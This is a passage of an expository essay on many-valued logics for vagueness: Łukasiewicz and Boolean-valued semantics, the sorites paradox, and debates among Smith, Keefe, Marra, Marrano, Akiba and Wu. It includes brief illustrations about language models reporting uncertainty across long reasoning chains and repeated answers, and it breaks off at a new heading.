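The strong version of "A or not-A" has the value 1 at every height, since x and 1 − x always add up to 1. The weak version has the value 1 only when x is 0 or 1. Marra (2013) notes in *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* that adding the weak version to Łukasiewicz's axioms gives classical logic.

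The strong "or" keeps the law of excluded middle, which most people accept, but it also makes "He is tall or he is tall" completely true, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Repeating a half-true claim should not make it truer, and the weak "or" gives the repeated claim 0.5. No truth-functional "or" can give 1 to "tall or not tall" and 0.5 to "tall or tall" for this man, because in both cases the parts have the values 0.5 and 0.5. A logician who uses degrees of truth therefore has to decide which "or" a speaker means, or accept one of these results.

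### A heap removed in 100 spoonfuls

The paradox of the heap has the same form as the paradox about tall men. Suppose someone removes a pile of sand in 100 equal spoonfuls, and each spoonful lowers the value of "This is a heap" by 0.01. The value starts at 1 and reaches 0 when no sand is left.

The paradox needs 100 premises of the form "If this is a heap, it will still be a heap after losing one more spoonful." Once 40 spoonfuls are gone, the first part of the premise has the value 0.60 and the second part 0.59, so the whole premise has the value 1 − 0.60 + 0.59 = 0.99. The other 99 premises have the same value.

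A conditional has the value 0.99 only if its second part is exactly 0.01 less true than its first. If the starting statement is completely true and each of the 100 conditionals has the value 0.99, the conclusion therefore has the value 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0. Each inference is legitimate, but the conditionals are not quite true, and their small shortfalls add up to make the conclusion completely false.

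This explains why the argument is persuasive, since people easily mistake 0.99 for 1, and why nobody can find the faulty premise, since every premise is slightly faulty. On the hidden-threshold view, exactly one premise is false.

The explanation depends on Łukasiewicz's rule for "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two well-known alternatives. In both, a conditional is completely true when its second part is at least as true as its first. When the second part's value, y, is less than the first part's value, x, Gödel logic gives the conditional the value y, and product logic gives it y/x.

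| Spoonful | Value before and after | Łukasiewicz | Gödel | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 50th | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 90th | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 100th | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In Gödel logic the premises become less and less true as the pile shrinks, and the last one is completely false. So Gödel logic doesn't explain why all 100 premises seem equally acceptable.

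The even drop of 0.01 is also questionable, because the pile is then no longer completely a heap after a single spoonful is removed. Marrano's *Truth from comparison* (2016) discusses the same problem with basketball players. Kareem Abdul-Jabbar is 2.18 m and Michael Jordan 1.98 m, but both seem completely tall. If we allow for such clear cases, the value must stay at 1 for the first few spoonfuls, then fall, and finally stay at 0. Some premises are then completely true and others are not, although all the spoonfuls are alike. One spoonful must also be the last to leave the pile completely a heap, which creates a sharp boundary like the one degrees of truth were supposed to remove.

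### Long chains of nearly true statements

The same arithmetic applies when a language model reasons through a long series of statements, each nearly following from the one before. If a statement has the value p and the conditional leading to the next one has the value c, the next statement has a value of at least p + c − 1. Ten steps at 0.99 therefore guarantee a conclusion with a value of at least 0.90, fifty guarantee at least 0.50, and a hundred guarantee nothing. For a hundred steps to guarantee 0.90, each must have a value of at least 0.999.

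These figures are minimums. The truth value can rise along a chain, because a completely true conditional can lead from a less true statement to a truer one. But if all 100 conditionals in a chain have a value of exactly 0.99, each step lowers the truth value by 0.01, so a chain that starts at 1 ends at 0.

Suppose a model summarises a medical trial, then summarises its own summary, and so on. "Most patients improved somewhat" becomes "Most patients improved", then "Patients improved", and finally "The drug works". A reader who compares each version only with the previous one may accept them all, so it is safer to compare the last version with the original trial.

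Rating the chain by its worst step is also a mistake. The weak "and" does this, so it gives the opening statement and all 100 conditionals a combined value of 0.99, even though the conclusion has a value of 0. The strong "and" adds up how far each statement falls short of 1 and subtracts the total from 1, which gives 0.

Checking the facts can remove ordinary doubt but not these shortfalls in truth, so the remedy is to reword the steps. A precise statement such as "Two litres of sand are left" can be completely true, however long the chain of reasoning.

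### The case for degrees of truth

Nicholas Smith's book *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008) is one of the most thorough defences of degrees of truth. Fermüller (2010), in a review of the same title, explains that Smith's case rests on a definition of vagueness. A word such as "tall" is vague if, whenever two people are very similar in height, the statements that they are tall are very similar in how true they are. Smith calls this principle Closeness. "Exactly 1.70 m tall" does not satisfy it, since it is completely true of a man of 1.70 m and completely false of a man of 1.71 m.

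The paradox relies on Tolerance, the principle that a very small difference in height makes no difference to truth. Closeness is weaker because it allows tiny differences in truth, which can add up to a large one. Smith thinks people accept the paradox's premises because, in many circumstances, Closeness leads them to act as if they believed in Tolerance.

If truth has only two values, then somewhere in a series of people running from tall to not tall, "is tall" must be true of one person and false of the next. Adding one middle value doesn't remove the jump, because neighbours must still differ by a whole step somewhere. Smith calls this the jolt problem. He concludes that vagueness requires many degrees of truth, and he locates vagueness in the world itself as well as in how words relate to the world.

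An epistemicist, who believes in a sharp but unknowable threshold, can reply that the definition assumes what Smith needs to prove. For the epistemicist, every statement is either true or false, so two statements can't be "close" in truth value without being equal. Fermüller accepts that the definition favours Smith's theory, but thinks it fair to judge the definition as part of that theory and compare the whole with its rivals. His own doubts come from linguistics. Most linguists who study vague words keep to two truth values. Many also consider it essential that two people with full information may disagree about whether a borderline man is tall without either of them misusing the word. Degrees of truth do not explain that freedom, and Smith accounts for it separately, through context and unsettled meaning.

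Some critics of Bayesian reasoning look beyond vague words and point out that many useful statements are only approximately true, like the one about the shop 500 metres away, while others depend on context. If the only salt in a kitchen is inside a loaf of bread, "There is salt in the kitchen" is true in one sense, but not in the sense that matters to a cook. On this view, a claim's degree of truth reflects how many of its reasonable interpretations make it true, and a context can set a threshold for what counts as true. People may disagree about where to set the threshold for "bald", but anyone who counts one man as bald must also count a man with less hair.

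These critics also apply degrees to whole theories. Newton's mechanics is not exactly true, and neither is general relativity, which conflicts with quantum mechanics. But general relativity is closer to the truth than Newton's mechanics, which is closer than Aristotle's. Someone who can only assign probabilities to exact truth would have to treat all three as almost certainly false. This is probably the best argument for some notion of partial truth, because scientists often have to compare theories they know to be inexact.

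Approximate and ambiguous claims give only limited support to Łukasiewicz logic, because a number between 0 and 1 leaves out the information a listener usually needs. If a claim about the distance to a shop is slightly wrong, the listener needs the size of the error in metres. If a claim about salt is ambiguous, the listener needs to know which meaning the speaker had in mind. A single scale also can't cover meaningless sentences. "There is a tiger in the bath" is false and its negation is true, but both "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" and its negation are nonsense. Łukasiewicz logic gives the negation of a sentence with value x the value 1 − x, so if nonsense had a value near 0, its negation would be nearly true. Critics also acknowledge that a single scale may oversimplify, that fuzzy logic lacks most of the attractive properties of classical logic, and that nobody has explained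 what makes a claim true to one percentage and not another.

### Why 0.322 and not 0.321?

The philosopher Susan Haack complained in 1979 that fuzzy logic "imposes artificial precision", because instead of deciding whether a man of 5 ft 10 in is tall, as in classical logic, we must decide whether he is tall to degree 0.6 or 0.5. Rosanna Keefe sharpened the objection in 2000 by asking what could determine that her coat is red to degree 0.322 and not 0.321. If nothing could, using degrees of truth replaces one arbitrary boundary with infinitely many arbitrary numbers.

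The objection concerns the rule that converts a colour or a height into a degree of truth, so more precise measurement does not answer it. Petr Hájek, who did much to develop fuzzy logic, replied that logic studies which inferences are sound and does not assign degrees to particular statements. That is a fair description of a logician's work, but it does not answer Keefe's question.

Smith accepts that there is no single correct number. He holds that the way people use a word is compatible with many assignments of degrees, all equally acceptable. A man might be tall to degree 0.84 on one assignment and 0.90 on another. If a model reports that a claim is "87% true", that is one acceptable number among many, and a range would be more accurate. Smith's reply avoids false precision but keeps the idea that truth comes in degrees. Fermüller doubts that it is enough to handle borderline cases of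 borderline cases. The same worry applies to the range, since usage seems no more likely to fix its exact ends than to fix a single number.

#### Marra's reply

Marra argues that the objection combines two questions, one about logic and one about meaning, and that mathematicians have already answered the first. He does not claim to answer the objection fully.

The logical question is whether Łukasiewicz logic can distinguish between nearby degrees of truth without mentioning numbers. Let T be "He is tall", and let r be any degree from 0 to 1. The statements built from T with Łukasiewicz's connectives that are completely true when T has the value r form a maximally consistent theory, which is a consistent set that becomes inconsistent if we add any other statement built from T. Marra relies on a theorem that each degree has a different theory of this kind, and that there are no others. Classical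 logic has only two such theories about T, one containing T and one containing not-T.

Statements that contain no numbers can still distinguish degrees of truth. For example, we can join seven copies of "He is not tall" with the strong "or", which adds their values, up to a maximum of 1. If he is tall to degree 0.85, each copy has the value 0.15. The total is 1.05, so the combined statement has the value 1, which means it is completely true. If he is tall to degree 0.87, each copy has the value 0.13, and the combined statement has the value 0.91.

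Marra shows how to understand one such statement, for the degree ½, as a claim about a man's height. The statement is "If he is not tall, he is tall, and if he is tall, he is not tall," which is completely true only when "he is tall" has the value ½. A conditional is completely true when its first part is no truer than its second, so the statement means that he is as much a case of a tall man as of a short one. A statement with the value ½ is equivalent to its own negation, which is impossible in classical logic. Łukasiewicz used this fact when he introduced the third value, and it is also why his logic can give a value to the Liar.

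Marra gives no comparable reading for other degrees between 0 and 1, and says finding one needs new research. People have no intuitions about a compound such as "not tall" joined to itself seven times. Marra also doubts that Łukasiewicz logic suits "red", because "tall" has an opposite, "short", and "red" does not. If he is right about "red", his approach does not apply to Keefe's coat.

Marra's result implies that if a model's report of "87% true" is taken literally, the model must accept every statement in the theory for 0.87 and reject the rest, including the sevenfold one. A tester could in principle ask about such statements to find out whether the model treats 0.87 differently from 0.85. But even perfectly consistent answers would show only that the model can follow Łukasiewicz's rules, not that 0.87 is the right degree for this man.

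#### Marrano's reply

People often find it easier to judge that one statement is truer than another than to say how true either is, so Marrano treats "no more true than" as the basic relation between statements and sets conditions it must satisfy. For example, a contradiction must be less true than a logical truth, and "If A then B" must be as true as a logical truth exactly when A is no more true than B. She proves that if the comparisons meet these conditions, there are numbers from 0 to 1 that agree with them. The numbers are a convenient way to represent the comparisons and have no independent meaning.

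Defenders of fuzzy logic had already called the exact numbers artefacts of the model. Marrano thinks this defence fails unless they can also say which parts of the model are not artefacts. Her theory meets this requirement because only the comparisons in it describe how truth behaves.

Keefe also objects that degrees of truth are only another measure of height. Marrano can reply that height and degree of truth give different orderings. Abdul-Jabbar is taller than Jordan, but "Abdul-Jabbar is tall" is no truer than "Jordan is tall". We can also compare degrees of truth across different properties, as when someone says that one man is more clearly tall than another is bald.

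How much precision this removes depends on how many pairs of statements can be compared. Marrano allows some pairs to be incomparable, such as "Einstein is intelligent" and "Mozart is intelligent". Several assignments of numbers may then fit the same comparisons, so there is no need to choose between 0.322 and 0.321. But if every pair is comparable, including those with long statements built with Łukasiewicz's connectives, only one assignment fits and each statement has an exact value again. So the reply works only if some pairs are incomparable. Marrano also admits that complete truth still has a sharp boundary in her theory.

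Marrano's approach makes the paradox of the heap harder to explain. Without numbers, we can't say that a premise is "almost true", because an ordering contains no distances. She can say only that "If it is a heap now, it will be after one more spoonful" is at least as true as "If it is a heap now, it will be after fifty more". This partly explains why people accept the single step, but it doesn't show that the step is close to the truth. She also can't add up 100 small losses, so the warning about long chains of reasoning becomes vaguer, because the comparisons show that the final statement is less true than the first but not by how much.

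If a model reports "87% true" in Marrano's sense, the number only ranks the claim among others. The claim is truer than one the model rates at 80% and less true than one it rates at 90%, but the seven-point gap between 80% and 87% has no meaning of its own. Two models could rank all claims in the same order and still report 87% and 79% for the same claim, and the reports would not conflict. One could test such reports by asking a model which claim is truer in each of many pairs and checking whether its answers match the order of its percentages. A user who sees a single claim with its percentage learns very little from the number. A comparison such as "He is more clearly tall than his brother, but less clearly than his father" would tell the user more.

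## Truth values drawn from a Boolean algebra

Boolean-valued semantics can add truth values and still keep every law of classical logic because its values behave like sets rather than points on a line from 0 to 1. Sets can contain one another, overlap or have nothing in common.

Suppose again that a man's height is 1.75 m and that the minimum height for "tall" could be 1.70, 1.74, 1.78 or 1.82 m, but ignore how probable each minimum is. Let the truth value of a claim be the set of minimum heights that make it true. "He is tall" then has the value {1.70, 1.74}, and "He is not tall" has the value {1.78, 1.82}. A claim true under all four minimums has the top value, 1, and a claim true under none has the bottom value, 0. The set of four heights has 16 subsets, so there are 14 values between 0 and 1.

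### The rules for combining values

In general, a Boolean algebra is a set of values that includes 0 and 1 and has three operations: meet (⊓), join (⊔) and complement (−). For sets, the meet of two values contains the members they share, the join contains the members of either, and the complement contains everything that a value leaves out. The operations must obey these laws for all values x, y and z, and the first three laws must also hold with ⊓ and ⊔ exchanged:

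- x ⊓ y = y ⊓ x, and x ⊓ (y ⊓ z) = (x ⊓ y) ⊓ z
- x ⊓ (y ⊔ z) = (x ⊓ y) ⊔ (x ⊓ z)
- x ⊓ (x ⊔ y) = x
- x ⊔ −x = 1, and x ⊓ −x = 0

The values also have an order, in which x ≤ y means that x ⊓ y = x. For sets, x ≤ y means that x is a subset of y. The algebra is complete if every collection of its values, even an infinite one, has a join, which is the lowest value that is at least as high as all of them. Every collection then has a meet too. The semantics requires completeness because "some" and "all" can range over infinitely many things.

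Let A be "The man of 1.75 m is tall", with the value {1.70, 1.74}, and let B be "The man of 1.80 m is tall", with the value {1.70, 1.74, 1.78}. Suppose nobody else is in the room.

| Statement | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Not A | Complement | {1.78, 1.82} |
| A and B | Meet | {1.70, 1.74} |
| A or B | Join | {1.70, 1.74, 1.78} |
| Everyone in the room is tall | Meet over all the people | {1.70, 1.74} |
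| Someone in the room is tall | Join over all the people | {1.70, 1.74, 1.78} |

"A or not-A" has the value 1 whatever value A has, because x ⊔ −x = 1 in every Boolean algebra. In the example, {1.70, 1.74} and {1.78, 1.82} together contain all four heights. "A and not-A" always has the value 0. "The man of 1.75 m is tall and the man of 1.80 m is not" also has the value 0, because no minimum height includes the shorter man and excludes the taller one.

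These rules also need only one kind of "or", whereas Łukasiewicz logic requires a choice between two. "Tall" and "not tall" now have different intermediate values, so the same "or" gives 1 for "tall or not tall" and {1.70, 1.74} for "tall or tall". The values of the parts still determine the value of the whole.

Xinhe Wu's *Boolean-Valued Models and Their Applications* (2022) develops the general theory. Any statement that can be proved in first-order logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all") has the value 1 in every Boolean-valued model. Conversely, any statement that has the value 1 in every such model can be proved in first-order logic. *Useful axioms* (2016) points out that this converse is trivial, because two-valued models are themselves Boolean-valued models, and first-order logic can prove any statement that is true in all two-valued models.

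If every premise has at least the value b, so does any conclusion that follows from them, even when b is an intermediate value. For example, if all the premises hold for the minimum heights 1.70 and 1.74, the conclusion also holds for both.

### Independence proofs in set theory

Mathematicians developed these models to study what the axioms of set theory can and cannot prove. In 1963 Paul Cohen introduced forcing, a technique for showing that the standard axioms leave certain questions open. The most famous is the continuum hypothesis, which says that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers. According to *Boolean-Valued Sets as Arbitrary Objects* (Horsten, 2020), Dana Scott and Robert Solovay, and independently Petr Vopěnka, found a version of forcing that uses Boolean values, and Scott published the first description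 in 1967. *Keisler's Order and Full Boolean-Valued Models* (2018) traces the older, general idea of a Boolean-valued model to Andrzej Mostowski.

In such a proof, a mathematician builds a model in which all the axioms have the value 1, so everything they prove also has the value 1. The axioms therefore cannot prove a statement whose value is below 1, and they cannot refute one whose value is above 0. In Scott's model the continuum hypothesis has the value 0, so the axioms cannot prove it. Kurt Gödel had already shown that they cannot refute it.

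Scott's truth values came from probability theory. Each was an event, meaning a set of possible outcomes of a random process. Two events counted as the same truth value if they differed only by outcomes with a total probability of 0. The real numbers in his model were random quantities, whose values depended on the outcome. The truth value of "These two numbers are equal" was roughly the set of outcomes in which they had the same value.

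### A line of degrees or the classical laws

Classical logic uses the values 0 and 1, which lie on a line and also form a Boolean algebra. Xinhe Wu (2022), in *Boolean Mereology*, observes that no larger set of values can do both. This is because any value x and its complement −x are comparable on a line, so either x ≤ −x or −x ≤ x. If x ≤ −x, then x = x ⊓ −x = 0. If −x ≤ x, then −x = 0 and so x = 1. A logic with intermediate values must therefore give up either the line, as Boolean-valued semantics does, or some of the Boolean laws, as fuzzy logic does.

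Wu prefers to give up the linear ordering of truth values, and argues from examples in mereology, the study of parts and wholes. A cat called Tibbles has a loose whisker, and it is unclear whether the whisker is still part of the cat. If another whisker is looser still, it seems to be part of Tibbles to a lower degree, and both kinds of semantics can represent that. But Wu thinks it makes no sense to compare the degree to which the whisker is part of Tibbles with the degree to which a tree at the edge of Mount Kilimanjaro is part of the mountain, or even to call the two degrees equal. In a linear ordering, one degree must be higher or the two must be equal, whereas every Boolean algebra with more than two values has pairs in which neither value is at least as high as the other.

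This is a good argument against putting truth values on a line, but orderings other than Boolean algebras also allow incomparable values. Akiba (2014), in *Boolean-Valued Sets as Vague Sets*, notes that Joseph Goguen, though sympathetic to fuzzy logic, developed a theory with incomparable values in 1969, and that its framework is not Boolean in general. Marrano's comparisons, which leave "Einstein is intelligent" and "Mozart is intelligent" unranked, do not require a Boolean algebra either.

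Using sets as truth values can also leave too many pairs of claims unranked. Suppose that the possible meanings of "tall" and "bald" vary independently. If one man is barely tall enough to be a borderline case of "tall" and another falls just short of being definitely bald, many people will say that the second man is more clearly bald than the first is tall. But some combinations of meanings make only the claim about height true, and others make only the claim about baldness true. Neither claim's set of combinations contains the other's, so the theory cannot rank the two claims, however large the difference between them seems.

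Wu's other main argument is about the classical laws. Suppose that the whisker is part of Tibbles to degree 0.5. Classical mereology implies that everything apart from Tibbles makes up a further object, the rest of the world. The whisker must belong to Tibbles or to the rest of the world, but not to both. If "or" takes the larger degree and "and" the smaller, the whisker must belong to the rest of the world to some degree x such that the larger of x and 0.5 is 1 and the smaller is 0. No number meets both conditions. In a Boolean algebra, the complement of the value of "the whisker is part of Tibbles" meets both.

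This refutes fuzzy theories that take the larger degree for "or" and the smaller for "and". The strong connectives of Łukasiewicz logic allow x = 0.5, but they make "p or p" completely true when p is only half true. The best reason to choose a Boolean algebra is therefore that one "or" and one "and" satisfy all the classical laws together.

### Ways of making language precise

Ken Akiba applies Boolean values to vagueness in general. The value of a sentence is the set of precisifications that make it true. A precisification is a way of giving vague words exact meanings, such as choosing one of the four minimum heights for "tall". Wu leaves open whether vagueness belongs to language or to things themselves, so Tibbles could be a vague object even if the word "Tibbles" had a definite meaning.

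A precisification may be incomplete. Suppose someone decides only that the minimum height for "tall" is between 1.70 and 1.80 m. This makes neither "The man of 1.75 m is tall" nor its negation true. But however they narrow the range, they can narrow it further until one of the two is true. In Akiba's theory, that is enough for the incomplete precisification to make "He is tall or he is not tall" true.

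An older theory, supervaluationism, uses the same possible meanings, or precisifications, but keeps less information about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sentence is "super-true" if every precisification makes it true, "super-false" if every one makes it false, and otherwise neither. "He is tall" is therefore neither for a man of 1.75 m and neither for a man of 1.80 m, although more of the possible minimum heights count the second man as tall. The two cases differ if the truth value is the whole set of precisifications that make the sentence true. The philosopher Hartry Field describes supervaluationists as already using such values, which he calls "Boolean degrees".

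The paradox of the heap shows the strengths and weaknesses of this approach. Suppose a pile could stop being a heap at any one of 100 spoonfuls, which gives 100 precisifications of "heap". With each spoonful removed, the value of "This is a heap" loses one member, so it falls gradually from 1 to 0. Each of the paradox's 100 premises is false under exactly one precisification, so its value is just short of 1. But no precisification makes all 100 premises true, so their meet is 0.

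The drawback is that "One of these spoonfuls turns the heap into something that is not a heap" has the value 1, because it is true however we make "heap" precise, even though no particular spoonful certainly makes that change. Anyone who rejects Williamson's hidden threshold may find this almost as hard to believe. One can also ask why a sentence with a vague word should count as true merely because it would be true if the word were precise. Akiba can reply that denying the sentence would break a classical law, but that will not persuade someone who already doubts that classical laws apply to vague words.

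### Twenty samples and twenty citations

The same mathematics can describe variation in a language model's answers. Suppose someone asks a model 20 times which of the 20 citations in an article are wrong. Each answer names a different citation as wrong and declares the other 19 correct. Let the value of a claim be the set of answers that assert or imply it.

The value of "Citation 7 is wrong" is the set containing only the answer that names citation 7. The value for each other citation likewise contains only the answer that names it. The value of "Some citation is wrong" is the join of these 20 values, which contains all 20 answers and is therefore 1. "All the citations are correct" has the value 0, although each citation is correct according to 19 of the 20 answers.

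Suppose that we instead give each claim a degree equal to its share of the answers. "Citation 7 is wrong" gets 0.05, and so does the same claim about every other citation. If "some" takes the largest of these degrees, "Some citation is wrong" also gets 0.05, even though every answer implies it. The strong "or" of Łukasiewicz logic adds the degrees and reaches 1, which is right here but wrong if the answers have a different pattern:

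| Pattern of answers | Share of answers that report an error | Largest degree | Strong "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer names a different citation | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| One answer names all 20 citations, and 19 answers name none | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

The 20 degrees are the same in both rows, so no rule that uses only those degrees can give the right result in both. The sets contain the missing information because they record which claims are true together. In the first case, the model should tell its user that one of the citations is wrong but that it cannot identify which, and a list of twenty 95% confidence levels would not convey that.

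The same calculation applies if a model writes a list of 20 citations 20 times and makes an error in a different position each time. If the value of a claim is the set of lists for which it is true, "Some citation is wrong" again has the value 1, although no position contains an error in every list.

In a Boolean-valued model, a claim that something has a certain property can be true even though no instance of the claim is true, which Wu calls "intriguing and perhaps weird". Wu says this can also happen with names. If "Tibbles" could refer to any of several precise collections of matter, with or without the loose whisker, then "Exactly one thing is Tibbles" has the value 1 although no particular collection is definitely Tibbles. The citation example makes this seem less strange, since people often know that something is wrong before they know what it is.

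The example works only if every answer settles every claim consistently. If one answer doesn't mention citation 7, the answers that call it correct are no longer the complement of those that call it wrong, and the Boolean laws fail. They also fail if an answer contradicts itself. A researcher would have to ask follow-up questions until every answer did this, or use a different set of values. The value 1 means only that all 20 answers agree, and they could all be wrong. It also doesn't guarantee that the next answer will agree, since a model that reports an error in only 86% of its answers has about a 5% chance of doing so 20 times in a row.

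### Turning Boolean values into percentages

Most users would rather have a number than a set. A measure assigns each Boolean value a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for the top value, and the measure of the union of two non-overlapping values is the sum of their measures. With the probabilities from the earlier table of minimum heights (0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2) as weights, {1.70, 1.74} has measure 0.5.

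Haim Gaifman in 1964, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss in 1966, worked out how to assign probabilities to sentences that contain "some" and "all". In Gaifman's treatment, the probability of "Some citation is wrong" is the limit of the probabilities of "Citation 1 is wrong", "Citation 1 or 2 is wrong", and so on. In the example, these probabilities rise from 0.05 to 0.10 and eventually to 1, whereas the largest probability that any single citation is wrong stays at 0.05.

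Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, apply the idea to vagueness. They weight each precisification by how admissible it is, and define the degree of a sentence as the total weight of the precisifications that make it true. They prove that these degrees obey the probability axioms. One of their examples, taken from Williamson, is a man falling asleep. At some moment "He is awake" and "He is asleep" are equally true. If a conjunction takes the smaller of its parts' degrees, "He is awake and he is asleep" is then just as true as either part. With weighted precisifications it has degree 0, because no precisification makes both parts true.

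Degrees drawn from a Boolean algebra can represent either how true a sentence is or how far it is rational to accept it. The mathematics is the same for both, so a reader can't tell from a percentage alone which one it represents.

A Boolean value can also distinguish the two sources of a 0.5 described earlier, missing information about the man's height and disagreement about the meaning of "tall". If the value is a set of pairs, each containing a possible height for the man and a possible minimum height for "tall", the two cases have different values, even though the measure assigns 0.5 to both.

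A measure also discards the relations between claims. Suppose ten of a model's twenty answers assert X and ten assert Y. If the same ten answers assert both, "X and Y" has measure 0.5. If ten assert only X and the other ten assert only Y, it has measure 0. X and Y each have measure 0.5 in both cases, so determining the measure of "X and Y" requires knowing which answers are in each set.

Incomparable values also disappear, because once the tree and the whisker each have a number, one must be at least as much a part of its whole as the other. In models with infinitely many possibilities, a measure may not separate the possible from the impossible. If a pointer can stop anywhere on a dial, stopping at exactly 90 degrees has probability 0, like an impossible event, although it could happen. Scott treats events as the same when they differ only by probability 0, which removes this distinction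 from the algebra itself.

Akiba goes further and holds that the values cannot become "meaningful numerical degrees", because many of them are incomparable. He considers a method by the mathematician Zhang Jinwen for assigning numbers, under which p may have the value 5/8 and q 3/8, while "p and q" has 1/8 and "p or q" has 7/8. Akiba thinks these numbers make no intuitive sense, since "p or not-p" still has the value 1 and "p and not-p" has 0.

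But a measure can produce exactly these values. Take eight equally weighted precisifications, numbered 1 to 8, and let p be true on 1 to 5 and q on 5 to 7. Both are true only on 5, so "p and q" gets 1/8, and at least one is true on 1 to 7, so "p or q" gets 7/8. "Not p" is true on 6 to 8, which gives it the same measure as q, 3/8, but it does not overlap with p, so "p and not p" gets 0. The values look odd only if one expects 5/8 and 3/8 to determine the values of the compound sentences.

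Akiba has a better case when he appeals to the ordering. If one value contains another, every measure gives the containing value at least as high a number. If neither contains the other, their ranking depends on the weights and is only as meaningful as the weights are. The man of 1.75 m is tall under {1.70, 1.74}. Suppose another claim is true only under {1.74, 1.78}. With the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, that claim has the measure 0.6 and ranks above "He is tall", but swapping the weights of 1.70 and 1.78 puts it below.

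Whether the numbers mean anything depends on where the weights come from. In the citation example, the model produces each answer by the same random process, so it is reasonable to weight the answers equally, and the share that make a claim estimates how often the model will make it. For "tall", someone would have to determine how admissible each minimum height is. Surveys of speakers could supply weights, but Keefe's objection to exact degrees of truth would apply to them too. Akiba's claim is too strong for Boolean values in general, but it is reasonable for vague words whose possible meanings have no natural weights.

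### Whether Boolean values reduce to true and false

A critic can object that all this only describes ordinary two-valued possibilities in a new way. The objection has a precise mathematical form. An ultrafilter is a way of selecting some of the values in a Boolean algebra to count as true. It must meet four conditions:

- It includes 1 and excludes 0.
- If it includes x and x ≤ y, it includes y.
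- If it includes x and y, it includes x ⊓ y.
- For every x, it includes either x or −x.

If every value selected by an ultrafilter counts as "true" and every other value as "false", then "and", "or" and "not" follow the usual two-valued rules. In a finite algebra of sets, each ultrafilter corresponds to one possibility. If we choose the minimum height 1.74, the selected sets are those that contain 1.74, and the man of 1.75 m is tall. If we choose answer 7 in the citation example, citation 7 is wrong and the rest are correct.

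Set theorists use this conversion to show that a statement is consistent with the axioms, as *Well-founded Boolean ultrapowers as large cardinal embeddings* (2012) describes. They find a model in which the statement has a value other than 0, choose an ultrafilter that includes that value, and obtain an ordinary two-valued model in which the axioms and the statement are true.

The conversion is less simple for "some" and "all". According to *Boolean valued models, presheaves, and étalé spaces* (2020), it works for statements with these words if the model is "full". Roughly, a model is full if, for every statement "Something is F", it contains an object for which "This is F" has the same value. The conversion can fail if the model isn't full. For example, there might be infinitely many answers and citations, where answer 1 names only citation 1 as wrong, answer 2 names only citation 2, and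 so on. Some ultrafilters exclude every finite set of answers. Under these, "Some citation is wrong" is true because its value contains all the answers, but "Citation 1 is wrong" is false because its value contains only answer 1. The same goes for every other citation.

The solution is to add an object that varies between answers, "the citation that the answer names". It is citation 1 in answer 1 and citation 2 in answer 2, and the sentence "The citation that the answer names is wrong" has the value 1. Horsten similarly interprets the random numbers in Scott's model as "arbitrary objects" that can be different things in different states. *Useful axioms* gives the general construction, which combines a family of two-valued models into a single full model whose truth values are subsets of the family. *Keisler's Order and Full Boolean-Valued Models* notes that without such objects, only sufficiently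 "generic" ultrafilters give the right results.

Akiba would reply to the critic that there is no special reason to treat two values as the real ones. He points out that classical logic defined with two truth values permits exactly the same deductions as Boolean-valued logic. According to a description of his later book, it is a mistake to think of classical logic as essentially two-valued, since algebras with 4, 8 or 16 values work equally well. This equivalence means that logic alone gives no reason to prefer two values, but it doesn't establish that any claim really has an intermediate value.

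Wu shows how to turn any supervaluationist model, which is a collection of two-valued models, into a Boolean-valued one. Wu admits that the change makes no significant mathematical difference, but it has two philosophical benefits. Borderline claims can then have different statuses, some comparable and some not, and the values of compound claims depend only on the values of their parts.

Applying an ultrafilter removes these benefits. The citation example has 20 ultrafilters, and each makes a particular citation wrong. None of them represents the case where some citation is wrong and it could be any of the 20. To represent that, the critic has to keep all 20 two-valued models and record which claims are true in each, which is the same as giving the claims values in the Boolean algebra.

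The critic could avoid choosing an ultrafilter by counting only the value 1 as true and every other value as false. In the 1970s the Polish logician Roman Suszko used this kind of reduction to argue that all many-valued logics have only two logical values. But under this reduction "or" is no longer truth-functional. For the man of 1.75 m, "He is tall" and "He is not tall" are both false, but "He is tall or he is not tall" is true. "He is tall or he is tall" also joins two false claims, yet it is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a logic that needs more than two values to be truth-functional loses that property when reduced to two. Suszko's method also applies to Łukasiewicz logic, so it gives no reason to reject Boolean values in particular.

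Horsten points out that a Boolean algebra may have no maximally specific states, in which case its values do not consist of complete possibilities. Suppose that someone picks a random point on a ruler and, like Scott, we ignore differences of probability 0. Every event with positive probability can be divided into smaller events that also have positive probability. A single point has probability 0, so it is not a separate value. Such an algebra still has ultrafilters, but unlike those in the example of the four minimum heights, they do not pick out one outcome.

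For ordinary uncertainty, however, the critic is mostly right. The bridge opened in one particular year, and probability theory also starts with a set of possible years before assigning any numbers. Boolean values are useful there for recording how claims are related, but they add no new kind of truth. For the man of 1.75 m, whether the critic is right depends on whether one of the minimum heights is correct. Williamson holds that one is, so the intermediate value reflects ignorance. If none is, the set is the most specific truth value the claim has. There is an ultrafilter for each of the four heights, and the man is tall under only two of them. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer any of the four.

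## Separate values for "neither" and "both"

Suppose a bridge opened in either 1932 or 1935, and a model has to judge whether it opened in 1932. The model may have no record of the opening, or two equally reliable records, one for each year. Either way, 0.5 is a reasonable credence. But a user who reads "50%" can't tell whether to look for a record or to find out which of two records is wrong. Critics of single-number reports conclude that a model needs separate values for a lack of evidence and for conflicting evidence.

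A defender of probability can reply that the two situations are the same for anyone betting on the date. If each record independently has a 90% chance of being right, a record for 1932 multiplies the odds of 1932 by 9 and a record for 1935 divides them by 9, so the pair leaves the odds unchanged. A further record for 1932 would raise the credence to 0.9 in either situation. The situations differ in the model's other credences. If two records disagree, at least one is wrong, which may be a reason to trust the whole archive less. A single number doesn't convey this, as with the man of 1.75 m.

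### Belnap's computer

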